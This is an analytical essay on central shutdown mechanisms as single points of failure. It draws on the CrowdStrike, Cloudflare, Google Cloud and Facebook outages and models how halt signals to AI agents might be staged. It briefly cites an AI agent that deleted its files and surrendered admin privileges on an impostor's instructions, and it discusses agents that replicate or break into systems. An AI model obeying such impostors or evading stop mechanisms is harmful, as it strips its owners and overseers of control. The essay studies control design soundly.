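# Centralized shutdown mechanisms as single points of failure and abuse

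## What a central shutdown mechanism is and how it can do harm

A central shutdown mechanism, or central stop, is any arrangement by which one authority can halt, disable or remove many systems, accounts or items that it does not operate directly. Aviation regulators can ground whole aircraft types, certificate issuers can revoke the credentials behind secure websites, and web hosts can take down their customers' pages. The stop authority is the person, body or key holder able to trigger the stop. These powers exist because dangerous things sometimes have to be stopped quickly and everywhere, but they can also be used by mistake or for a bad reason. Although people install a central stop for safety, it can become a single point of failure, which is a component whose failure alone brings down everything that depends on it.

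### The escalator button

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, starts from a far simpler device, the red button beside an escalator. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in the Boston area's transit system. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. In the next 22 minutes, more than a dozen people passed him, according to *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (Infobae, 2026), a press account that drew on surveillance video. Two of them tried briefly to help. Nobody pressed the marked button, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

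The button worked. On July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time the person ahead of her pressed it. WHDH (2026), a local broadcaster, reported a hand injury. Between the two accidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders what the buttons are for. Two accidents are too few to credit the campaign with the difference, but they show how much the outcome can depend on one bystander.

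An escalator slows gradually in a routine halt so that riders keep their footing, but an emergency stop is immediate, and a needless one can injure people. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority avoided publicizing its escalators' emergency stop buttons for years because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London uses a fine to deter pranksters.

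A shutdown mechanism can fail in two ways. A missed stop is absent, too late or ineffective when somebody needs it, as happened at Davis station in February. A false stop halts something that should have kept running.

### Five parts of a central stop

An escalator's stop button halts one machine, in full view of the person who presses it. A central stop acts at a distance and on many things at once, so its designers have more to settle in advance. Perez analyzes stops by asking what people can technically halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. For a central stop, it helps to adapt these questions into five parts: who may trigger it, what evidence is required and whose knowledge counts, which channel carries the command, how much it halts, and how to undo it.

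The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, which Perez describes in detail, has all five. The US Federal Aviation Administration triggered it by its own order, without going to court. It acted on the evidence investigators had within days of the second of two crashes, before anyone had established a cause. The channel was a legal order, effective immediately, that airlines had to carry out themselves. The order reached every aircraft of the type that US airlines operated or that flew in US airspace, except that planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The way back required repairs. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after twenty months, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

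Many central stops are much vaguer than this. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to press the button when purchased software has AI embedded in it. In Perez's reading, current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to resume afterward. Lifting a stop may not restore what was there before. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, and the government issued a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

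*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a technical paper, defines a kill switch as a safety device that immediately halts a running system once somebody activates it, though people often use the term more broadly. The paper bases its definition on industrial emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls, and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. In all of these, the power to halt the machine lies in its surroundings and does not depend on the running process.

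A revocation, by contrast, leaves the system running. The issuer of a credential, such as a digital certificate or an access key, declares it invalid before its expiry date, but this has an effect only when other parties check the credential and turn the holder away. A takedown begins when an outsider, such as a copyright holder, sends a complaint (a takedown notice) to an intermediary, such as a web host. The intermediary then removes the material or cuts off the service, often without knowing whether the complaint is true. An account suspension is a provider's decision about its own customer. It can block everything the customer does through the account, including work unrelated to the alleged offense.

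An AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools, accounts and other services, is exposed to all of these because it depends on several companies at once. The model provider can stop answering its requests. The cloud host can shut down the server it runs on. Whoever issued its credentials can revoke them. A tool registry, the directory in which agents find tools, can delist one, and a gateway, the checkpoint through which their requests pass, can block traffic. A domain registry can disable a web address the agent relies on (registries and registrars joined the effort to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008). A payment service can freeze its money. None of these actions halts the whole agent. As Perez points out, a program that loses one tool may retry or find another, and messages it has already sent are not undone. Jason Rebholz, who runs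 a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch for AI would be like trying to shut down the internet globally. The existing mechanisms are partial stops, each controlled by a company that also serves many other customers.

### Four ways of doing harm

Any large service has a control plane, the systems that configure and command the ones doing the service's work. A central shutdown mechanism is part of the control plane, which explains much of its danger. A wrong command from the control plane can reach every server, whereas a fault in one server affects only that server's users. The usual measure of this danger is blast radius, the number of systems or people one wrong action reaches before anyone can contain it. Operators normally limit it with a staged rollout, which sends a change to a small group first, but an emergency stop leaves little time for that.

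A shutdown mechanism can do harm simply because it is faulty, including when it leaves the stopped system in an unsafe state. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing forty-seven people. Shutting down the burning engine was right, but the air brakes depended on that engine. Perez uses the accident to show that a halt is only as safe as the state it leaves.

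People can also be unable to stop a system when they need to. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an AI agent controls a connected oven that overheats while the only person at home is a child, who has no account and so cannot switch it off. A system can also lose contact with the authority it should check with before carrying on. A fail-open system then continues and a fail-closed system halts. A London railway rule of 1898 was fail-closed. Guards protected a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it, and a driver who ran over one had to stop and then go on cautiously. If he then saw no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

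Whether a system should fail open or fail closed depends on its use. A security requirement for firewalls and similar devices, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015), requires them to fail closed, denying all traffic, because a device that fails open may let outsiders in or confidential data out. An electric lock on a fire exit should instead release when the power fails, even though that leaves the building open to thieves. With a central stop, the choice determines which error an outage produces. If every system must get permission from one server and all of them fail closed, losing that server causes a false stop for all of them. If they fail open, an attacker can prevent a stop just by blocking the connection.

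The third danger is capture by an outside attacker or an insider. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports place in Saudi Arabia. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, which bring the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The attack was discovered only because the malware accidentally shut the plant down. Anyone who controls these devices can deliberately cause either of the two errors, by disabling the shutdown before a disaster or triggering it when nothing is wrong.

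People can misuse a shutdown mechanism without breaking into it. Any passenger may pull a train's alarm in an emergency, and Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or nearly 19 minutes each. Whoever has the authority to stop a system may also be tricked into doing so, and so may a machine that takes orders. In one documented case that Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

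### Weighing false stops against missed ones

Making a stop easier to trigger usually means fewer missed stops and more false ones. A standard way to compare the two kinds of error is by expected harm, the probability of each error multiplied by the harm it would do.

Suppose a cloud host sees signs that an intruder has taken over a customer's service, and estimates a 5 percent chance that this has happened. A hijacked service left running would do $2 million of damage, and halting a healthy one would cost its owner $50,000. Leaving the service running has an expected cost of 0.05 × $2,000,000, or $100,000, while halting it has an expected cost of 0.95 × $50,000, or $47,500. The host should halt it, even though 19 out of 20 such halts will be false stops.

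Now suppose that the host's only switch cuts off ten such customers together, and that nobody suspects the other nine. Those nine lose $50,000 each whatever the truth about the tenth. That adds $450,000, raising the expected cost of using the switch to $497,500, against the same $100,000 for doing nothing. The host should now hold off, even though the evidence is as good as before. The probability above which it makes sense to halt the service rises from about 2.4 percent to about 24 percent, because the switch cuts off ten times as many customers.

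Real stop authorities seldom have figures this exact, and others often bear the losses. The host in the example does not pay for its customers' lost business unless a contract or a court requires it. The calculation also covers only cases where somebody decides whether to act, but a fault or an attacker can trigger a stop when nobody is considering one. If the switch reached 10,000 such customers, one wrongful shutdown would cost $500 million. Even at odds of one in a thousand per year, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year, and the switch would have to prevent at least that much damage to be worth having.

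A central shutdown mechanism may well fail to stop a system when it should, because missed stops are common even when someone has the authority, evidence and controls to act. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 percent of cases, according to Flight Safety Foundation research that Perez cites. In roughly four-fifths of the 1,213 AI incidents in Perez's study, nothing stopped the system.

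## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, crashing about 8.5 million of them. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals lost access to patient records. The update went through the channel CrowdStrike uses to configure its software to detect new threats. Nobody had attacked the company or intended to shut anything down, but a single command from a control plane still caused a large-scale false stop.

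### The Falcon sensor and its updates

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called the sensor on each computer it protects. The sensor watches what other programs do and blocks behavior that looks like an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls memory, files and hardware. Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, in user mode. If one crashes, Windows can close and restart it without rebooting, as Eric Geller explains in an article for Cybersecurity Dive. A defect in the kernel, however, can crash the whole computer.

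Security companies accept that risk because kernel code is fast, can detect every process start, and can block a malicious file before it reaches the disk. Falcon's driver, the component that runs in the kernel, loads early in startup so that it is already running if malware launches before ordinary programs.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. A sensor release is a new version of the software that goes through the company's internal tests and then Microsoft's certification program for Windows drivers. Rapid Response Content consists of matching rules that tell the existing software what to look for. CrowdStrike packs these rules into what it calls channel files and sends them out several times a day so that it can respond to new attack methods without changing the software.

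CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that the content of the sensor's channel files is "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver." That is accurate, but the data still determine what the driver does with its kernel privileges. Certification tests each sensor release with the channel files that exist at the time, so it cannot cover files CrowdStrike writes later.

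### The missing twenty-first value

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's engineers defined a template with 21 fields for later rules to test, but the sensor code that fed the template supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch stayed hidden for five months because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts anything, so the software never needed to fetch the missing value. The 12 automated test cases CrowdStrike ran while developing the template all used a wildcard in that field, as did the first rules it sent to customers. Those rules worked, which must have made the template look sound.

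On July 19 CrowdStrike released two new rules aimed at named pipes that attackers' remote-control tools had begun to use. One rule required a specific match in field 21. A program called the Content Validator checked the new file against the template's written definition, which listed 21 values, and passed it. CrowdStrike did not run the rules through the sensor's interpreter, which would have revealed that the sensor supplied fewer than 21 values, or try them on a small group of machines first.

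The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the interpreter tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read whatever lay next in memory and treated that as the address of the missing value, but the address was invalid. The interpreter lacked a bounds check, the usual protection against such out-of-bounds reads, which takes a line or two of code to compare the requested position with the length of the list. In an ordinary application the mistake might have closed one program, but in the kernel it made Windows halt the entire machine and show a blue error screen.

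Restarting often did not help, because the driver loaded again, read the same file and crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27. Machines that were switched off or offline for those 78 minutes were unaffected, but those already caught in the crash loop often could not stay up long enough to download the correction. CrowdStrike could not repair these machines over the internet, even though it had sent the faulty file that way. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, note that the repair required direct access to each computer. Typically a technician started the machine in safe mode, which loads few drivers, and deleted the file.

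About 97 percent of the affected devices were running again by July 24, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. Recovery took until July 29, ten days after the update, when CrowdStrike counted about 99 percent as many Windows sensors online as before it, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

### Hospitals and airlines

Microsoft published its estimate of 8.5 million affected devices the day after the outage. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) adds that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organizations that run critical services. Healthcare Brew reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, which switched to paper records.

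Tully and colleagues made the most careful measurement of the effect on hospitals, using a system they were already running to watch for ransomware attacks. Every few hours, from two weeks before the outage until two weeks after, they probed the internet addresses of US hospitals that use Epic's records software. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of addresses that responded was at least two standard deviations from normal, or if its interface for exchanging patient records stopped responding. Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34 percent) showed a disruption immediately after the update.

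Four researchers then examined 1,098 disrupted services to work out what each did. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring systems and access to medical scans. More than half of the 1,098 were unrelated to care or could not be identified. Of the disruptions that the address scans detected, about 58 percent ended within six hours and nearly 8 percent lasted more than two days.

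A scan from outside shows only that a system has stopped responding. Staff may have found ways to keep working, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients. They linked the disruptions to the update by timing, without confirming which hospitals ran Falcon. Since they looked only at Epic's customers, and could not easily see services in the cloud or behind firewalls, the 34 percent figure may not hold for US hospitals in general. Coincidence is still a poor explanation for the jump in recorded failures of record-exchange interfaces, from an average of six a day in the two weeks before the outage to 128 on the day itself.

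Delta Air Lines suffered more than any other US carrier. It canceled about 7,000 flights and estimates its losses at about $500 million, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). ITPro reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta's outdated systems prolonged its recovery and that the airline turned down their offers of help. CrowdStrike's file crashed the machines, but the state of a customer's own systems affected how long recovery took.

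### Delta's lawsuit and who bore the losses

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, accusing it of gross negligence and of installing the update without Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike filed its own suit that month, blaming Delta's negligence for the length of the disruption. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of Delta's case to proceed, including the gross negligence claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

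Part of the dispute is about consent. CrowdStrike says its subscription agreement authorized it to access and update Delta's systems, ch-aviation reports. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny. The judge found the allegations sufficient to support claims of unauthorized access, though Delta has yet to prove them. A customer that accepts automatic updates to kernel software gives the vendor the practical ability to halt the customer's machines, whether or not the contract mentions it.

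Delta's case was still in the courts in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. Delta might recover little money even if it wins. A commentator told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind.

Other plaintiffs have had less success against CrowdStrike. In June 2025 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, dismissed a suit by stranded airline passengers, ruling that the US Airline Deregulation Act barred their claims. The passengers appealed. In January 2026 he dismissed a suit by shareholders of the company, which had lost $25 billion of market value in 11 days. He found that they had not plausibly alleged an intent to defraud, but let them try to amend their complaint. Insurers absorbed some of the losses. United Airlines says that seven insurers paid its claim, and it is suing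 an eighth, Homesite, over a $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

### Changes at CrowdStrike and Microsoft

CrowdStrike fixed the specific fault within days, adding the missing bounds check on July 25. On July 27, its build tools began checking that every template received as many values as it defined. The company promised a hotfix for older sensors by August 9 and a stricter validator by August 19. It also began testing every field with something other than a wildcard.

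These repairs guard against mistakes the engineers now know about. CrowdStrike also adopted staged rollout, which can limit the damage from a bad file whatever is wrong with it. New rules now go to successively larger groups of machines, with a wait at each step. Customers can also choose where and when to install new rules, though delaying installation means receiving some protection later. By July 2025 CrowdStrike had added a feature that detects a crash loop and automatically moves the machine into safe mode, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

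Microsoft changed both Windows and its rules for other companies' security products. Members of its program for antivirus vendors must now release updates gradually and monitor the results, SecurityWeek reports. Microsoft also developed Quick Machine Recovery, a feature for repairing computers that cannot start normally. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* described the feature's general release in 2025, with control for administrators.

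Moving security products out of the kernel took longer. Microsoft began a private trial of a new platform for this purpose in July 2025 and made it generally available on November 17, 2026, as Microsoft's *What's next* announced. A security product can now run in user mode. Windows reports relevant activity to it, such as file changes or process starts, and blocks whatever the product instructs it to block. Falcon is due to support the platform in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike executive Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's existing kernel-level protection, so the company evidently does not plan to give up its kernel driver yet.

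IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that Microsoft has not banned such drivers. A product in user mode can still freeze or apply a bad rule, although Windows should be able to contain the failure. The article also notes that threat detection will depend increasingly on one central Windows component. A fault there could presumably weaken several vendors' products at once, whereas the 2024 fault affected only CrowdStrike's.

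### How far the comparison with a stop signal holds

CrowdStrike's faulty file, Channel File 291, was part of a protective update service. A signal built to halt AI agents or other software everywhere at once would share some of the properties that made it dangerous.

Privilege is one such feature. A program that can forcibly stop other programs needs more power over the machine than they have, so a defect in it can do more damage. A global halt signal would also need wide reach and high speed, or it would miss some targets or arrive too late. CrowdStrike's channel had both, and people had very little time to notice the error before it spread.

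Shared code matters as much as any of these factors. The affected machines belonged to unrelated organizations, but they all ran the same interpreter with the same flaw. A spare server does not help if it runs the same sensor and receives the same file. Linux and macOS machines were unaffected because they do not use Channel File 291. If a stop mechanism relied on the same software in every agent or data center, one fault could cause a false stop or a missed stop everywhere.

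CrowdStrike used its update channel every day, yet the mismatch went unnoticed for months because no rule had exercised field 21. Operators would seldom use a global stop at full scale, so its faults would be even more likely to stay hidden. Successful drills would be weak evidence of the stop's reliability if they always sent the same harmless command.

A halt signal could be safer in other respects. CrowdStrike kept writing new rules, and each new file could trigger an old bug. A halt signal can be a short, fixed message that engineers test thoroughly in advance. Much of this advantage disappears if the message has to specify its targets, such as all agents that use a certain model or tool, because the receiving software must then interpret rules again. A well-designed halt mechanism can also stop the target program while leaving the machine running and reachable, which would avoid much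 of the manual repair that was needed in July 2024.

The case is less informative about who should hold the power to order a shutdown, because nobody at CrowdStrike weighed evidence and decided to shut down airports. An emergency also leaves little time for staged rollout, the most general of the company's fixes.

In late 2026, CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" that stops unauthorized AI agents across a customer's organization and prevents them from running again (CrowdStrike, 2026). At launch it worked at a gateway that carries AI traffic, and the company said it would soon also work on the computers themselves, through the same Falcon sensor that failed in 2024. According to the announcement, an administrator at the customer triggers the switch, and the system logs every action. Giving each customer control should confine an administrator's mistake to one organization. It gives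 less protection against a fault in the sensor, because CrowdStrike supplies that software to all its customers who use the sensor.

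## Cloud and network outages, and how fast an emergency signal should spread

CrowdStrike's move to staged rollout made its updates safer but slower. Companies that run cloud services and large networks constantly face the same tradeoff, because they may need to change thousands of servers within seconds to block an attack or turn off a failing feature. Several have published detailed accounts of their outages, known as post-mortems. An off switch caused one of these outages and ended another. In Facebook's outage, engineers lost access to the network along with everyone else.

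### Cloudflare's killswitch

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. In early December 2025, its engineers were responding to a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's body in memory to inspect it. The engineers wanted to raise this limit to 1 megabyte to protect more customers, and they released the change gradually.

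During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty firewall rule. According to Cloudflare (2025), the killswitch works through a global configuration system, which then sent changes to every server within seconds instead of rolling them out gradually.

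Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects some traffic, and an action, such as blocking or logging it. The testing tool relied on an action called "execute," which runs a further set of rules. Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure and had used the killswitch successfully before, but never on an execute rule. The software correctly skipped the rule, so the further set of rules did not run. Because of a bug that had been in the code for years, a later step still tried to collect their results, and the whole request failed when it found none.

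The engineers sent the command at 08:47 UTC on December 5, and it reached the whole network within about a minute. Automated alerts followed at 08:50. The engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later, about 25 minutes after the failure began. The failure affected websites that used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its standard package of firewall rules, causing them to return errors for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The company's newer proxy, written in a programming language that prevents this type of mistake, kept working.

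The testing tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so waiting several hours to turn it off would have done almost no harm. The command still went everywhere at once, because the killswitch used the fastest channel for every command, urgent or not.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), an analysis by a reliability engineer, strongly favors killswitches. Engineers cannot foresee everything a large system will do, so they need ways to change its behavior while it runs. But every such control adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail.

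Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on November 18, which did not involve an off switch. Every few minutes, its systems automatically generate a file listing the traits that a machine learning model uses to recognize bots, and send it to the whole network. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, pushing it past a limit of 200 traits, and the software that read it crashed. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack and had to search for the cause, whereas in December they could look at the command they had just sent. They recovered by halting distribution of the file and inserting an old version by hand. The outage began at 11:20 UTC, and most traffic did not flow normally again until 14:30. Prince, the company's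 chief executive, promised several improvements, including "more global kill switches for features," but one of the existing killswitches caused the next outage 17 days after this one.

Two outages so close together are weak evidence that Cloudflare was becoming less reliable. Surfing Complexity illustrates this with plane crashes. If 12 crashes a year happened independently and at random, the chance of one in each month would be about 1 in 18,600, so clusters are normal. A better reason for Cloudflare to worry was that in both cases a configuration change had reached the entire network within seconds.

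### Code Orange: Fail Small

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a gap between how the company released new software and how it released configuration changes. New software went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and a bad result at any step triggered an automatic reversal. Configuration changes skipped all of this. The company concluded that the ability to change its network almost instantly was useful but rarely needed. On December 19 it announced a plan to close the gap, which it put ahead of all other work. By the end of March 2026 it intended to stage all configuration changes, make its systems cope better with errors, and give staff faster access in an emergency.

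Part of this work caused another outage. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and rely on Cloudflare to announce the routes to them, so that other networks know where to send traffic. Staff had been removing these blocks by hand at customers' request. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's explanation that automating this task was part of Code Orange. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the change withdrew customers' routes by mistake. Cyber Security News reports that the incident affected a quarter of all such address blocks and lasted just over six hours.

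One affected company, Laravel (2026), tried to restore its own routes through Cloudflare's dashboard but could not, because the dashboard had locked them as withdrawn and only Cloudflare could unlock them. Laravel's cloud service was disrupted for about three and a quarter hours. According to Laravel, Cloudflare acknowledged that some customers could not use the dashboard to restore their routes. Those customers had to wait for Cloudflare to reverse its mistaken withdrawal.

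In spring 2026 Cloudflare declared the project complete. A new system called Snapstone sends configuration changes out in stages "in most cases," so some can presumably still go everywhere at once. It monitors the effects and reverses changes that cause trouble. The company has also begun splitting services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Cloudflare expects that a bad change to the service that runs customers' programs will now reach only a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it.

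Cloudflare's servers now also "fail stale" where they can, which means that a server that receives a configuration file it cannot read keeps using the last good one. This would have prevented the November outage, but it is risky for a halt order, because a server that cannot read the order could discard it and keep running on its old settings.

A control plane can also fail while the services under it keep running. On November 26, 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard and API had a partial outage, but its network kept delivering cached pages and filtering attacks, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). That is much better than a general outage, but a customer who urgently needed to block something new might not have been able to.

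### Google's red button

Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025, also began with a change that spread too quickly, but an emergency control ended this one. A component called Service Control checks whether each request a program sends to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the failure came from code for additional quota checks that Google had added on May 29.

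Google had released that code region by region without problems, but the code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy record, and none existed yet. The staged rollout therefore tested very little, much as CrowdStrike's tests had missed the bug in Channel File 291. On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy record with blank fields entered Service Control's database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed worldwide, restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

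The engineers had included a "red button" in the code that could switch off the new checks. Google's staff began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The button was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had taken effect everywhere within 40.

Google's engineers built the button for one piece of code, whereas Cloudflare's killswitch worked on any firewall rule and therefore had to handle types of rules its engineers had never tried it on. Even so, the button's rollout finished about half an hour after the diagnosis, so a control prepared in advance can still be slow to take effect.

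Switching off the faulty code did not immediately restore service. In Google's larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together and all tried to read from the same database, overloading it. Service Control lacked the usual defense, randomized exponential backoff, in which each server waits longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay so that the servers do not all retry at once. Engineers had to limit how quickly copies restarted and send some of the load to other databases. The largest affected region, in Iowa, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. According to Google's preliminary timeline, relayed by TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), all the other regions had recovered about two hours after the outage began.

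Google's status page, which should have told customers about the outage, depended on the systems that had failed, and the first notice appeared about an hour late. GitLab, which hosts software projects, measured nearly three hours of disruption (Kyrala, 2025, *Incident Review*).

Google promised to spread such data gradually in future and to make Service Control fail open. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where the worst result is usually that some customers use more than their share, but it would be dangerous for a check that enforces a halt.

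### Facebook's engineers lose their own tools

On October 4, 2021, Facebook (now Meta) was unreachable for about six hours. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to measure capacity on the backbone, the private fiber network that links the company's data centers. The command instead cut every connection in the backbone, according to Facebook (2021), and an audit tool failed to block it because of a bug.

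A protective feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate its web addresses into the numerical addresses of its machines. If one of them cannot reach the data centers, it stops announcing its location to the rest of the internet, because its own connection is presumed to have failed. When one site has a problem, this sends traffic to the healthy ones. But the whole backbone was down, so all the servers stopped announcing their locations at once, and nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

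The engineers could not connect to the data centers in the normal way, and their separate emergency network was also down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate relied on DNS, which was unavailable. The company had to send people to the data centers, which are deliberately hard to enter and contain equipment that is hard to modify even with physical access.

All of this comes from Facebook's own account, which BTW Media cautions is not based on an independent investigation. Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about the audit tool, but a spokesman had nothing to add.

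If a dangerous program had been running in a Facebook data center that day, engineers could not have stopped it remotely. The broken backbone would have limited what the program could do to the outside world, but the program could have kept doing damage inside the building until somebody got in.

Facebook argues in its post that better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That is reasonable for a company whose main risk is intruders, but harder to accept for an emergency stop, which people need only on rare bad days.

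### Different companies, one dependency

Unrelated companies can also fail together because they use the same supplier. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a software fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted the addresses that other systems needed to find DynamoDB, a database service, in its Northern Virginia region. The failure spread to many other AWS services that depended on the database, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Some customers could not sign in to manage their systems in other regions, and for nearly three hours customers could not open support cases. The messaging app Signal was down for hours (heise online, *AWS Outage*, 2025).

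If several AI companies kept their stop controls on the same cloud service, an outage there could disable every company's controls, even if each had written its own software.

A safety control may itself be the shared component that fails. On February 27, 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini AI models, which caused the filter to lose capacity. Some requests to the models then failed because they had to pass through the filter. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers using any Gemini model through its Vertex AI platform saw more errors than usual for nearly two hours.

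### Weighing speed against staging

Suppose a stop authority can send a halt signal to a million AI agents either all at once or in stages, reaching 1 percent immediately, 10 percent after 5 minutes and all of them after 15.

If the signal is a mistake and somebody catches it within 5 minutes, the staged version stops 10,000 agents instead of a million. In a true emergency, staging lets the 90,000 agents in the second group run for 5 extra minutes and the remaining 900,000 run for 15, a total of 13.95 million extra agent-minutes.

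To compare these harms in a common unit, suppose that wrongly stopping one agent does as much harm as leaving one agent running for 1,000 minutes in a true emergency. If *p* is the probability that a signal is wrong, staging prevents an average of *p* × 990,000 × 1,000 agent-minutes of harm and adds an average of (1 − *p*) × 13,950,000. The two are equal when *p* is about 1.4 percent, so the authority should stage signals if they are wrong more often than that.

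The 1.4 percent threshold is low. When the potential harm is large, it can make sense to act on evidence that is usually wrong, as the cloud host did in the earlier example, where 19 out of 20 halts would be false. Any authority with such a policy would be far above the threshold. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, as shown in the following table, where each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

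| Assumption changed | Staging pays if signals are wrong more often than |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| People catch false stops after 5 minutes but before 15 | 1.5% |
| People catch only half of false stops in time | 2.7% |
| A false stop costs 100 minutes of delay per agent, not 1,000 | 12% |
| Harm per running agent doubles every 3 minutes | 11% |
| Harm per running agent doubles every 2 minutes | 32% |
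| Harm per running agent doubles every minute | 98% |

Catching a mistake a few minutes later makes little difference, but the rate at which harm grows matters far more. The basic model assumes that every minute of delay does equal damage. That might fit agents that steadily waste money, but not agents that copy themselves or break into more and more computers. If the harm doubles every minute, the last group to receive the signal does almost all the damage while waiting for it, and sending the signal in stages makes sense only if nearly every signal is false.

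In the model, the authority also picks the first group at random. If it knew which agents were dangerous, it could halt those first, and delaying the signal to the rest would do much less harm. The length of the stages matters too. If the authority waited only one minute before halting the remaining agents, the delay in a true emergency would fall to 990,000 agent-minutes and the threshold to about 0.1 percent, provided someone could spot a false stop within that minute.

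A faulty shutdown signal may be difficult to spot quickly. In both Cloudflare outages, automated checks detected trouble about three minutes after the first errors, so a five-minute pause would probably have been long enough and a one-minute pause too short. Those failures were easy to detect because websites that should have been working were returning errors. When an authority halts AI agents, a correct stop and a false one look much the same to a monitoring system because the agents go quiet either way. Monitoring can reveal that the signal has crashed a server or reached the wrong agents. But if the signal works as intended and the decision to send it was mistaken, or the sender was an impostor, somebody has to question the order.

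### Testing, limits and restarts

An operator can do much of the staging before an emergency by releasing the halt code gradually, testing it on every type of agent and leaving it in place. In an emergency, the signal then triggers code that has already run safely, so it can go to every agent at once with less risk. The tests have to actually trigger the halt on at least a few agents of each type. Google had installed its quota checks in every region, but they had never run, and Cloudflare had never tested a halt on its execute rules. Testing cannot protect against a mistaken or malicious order to halt.

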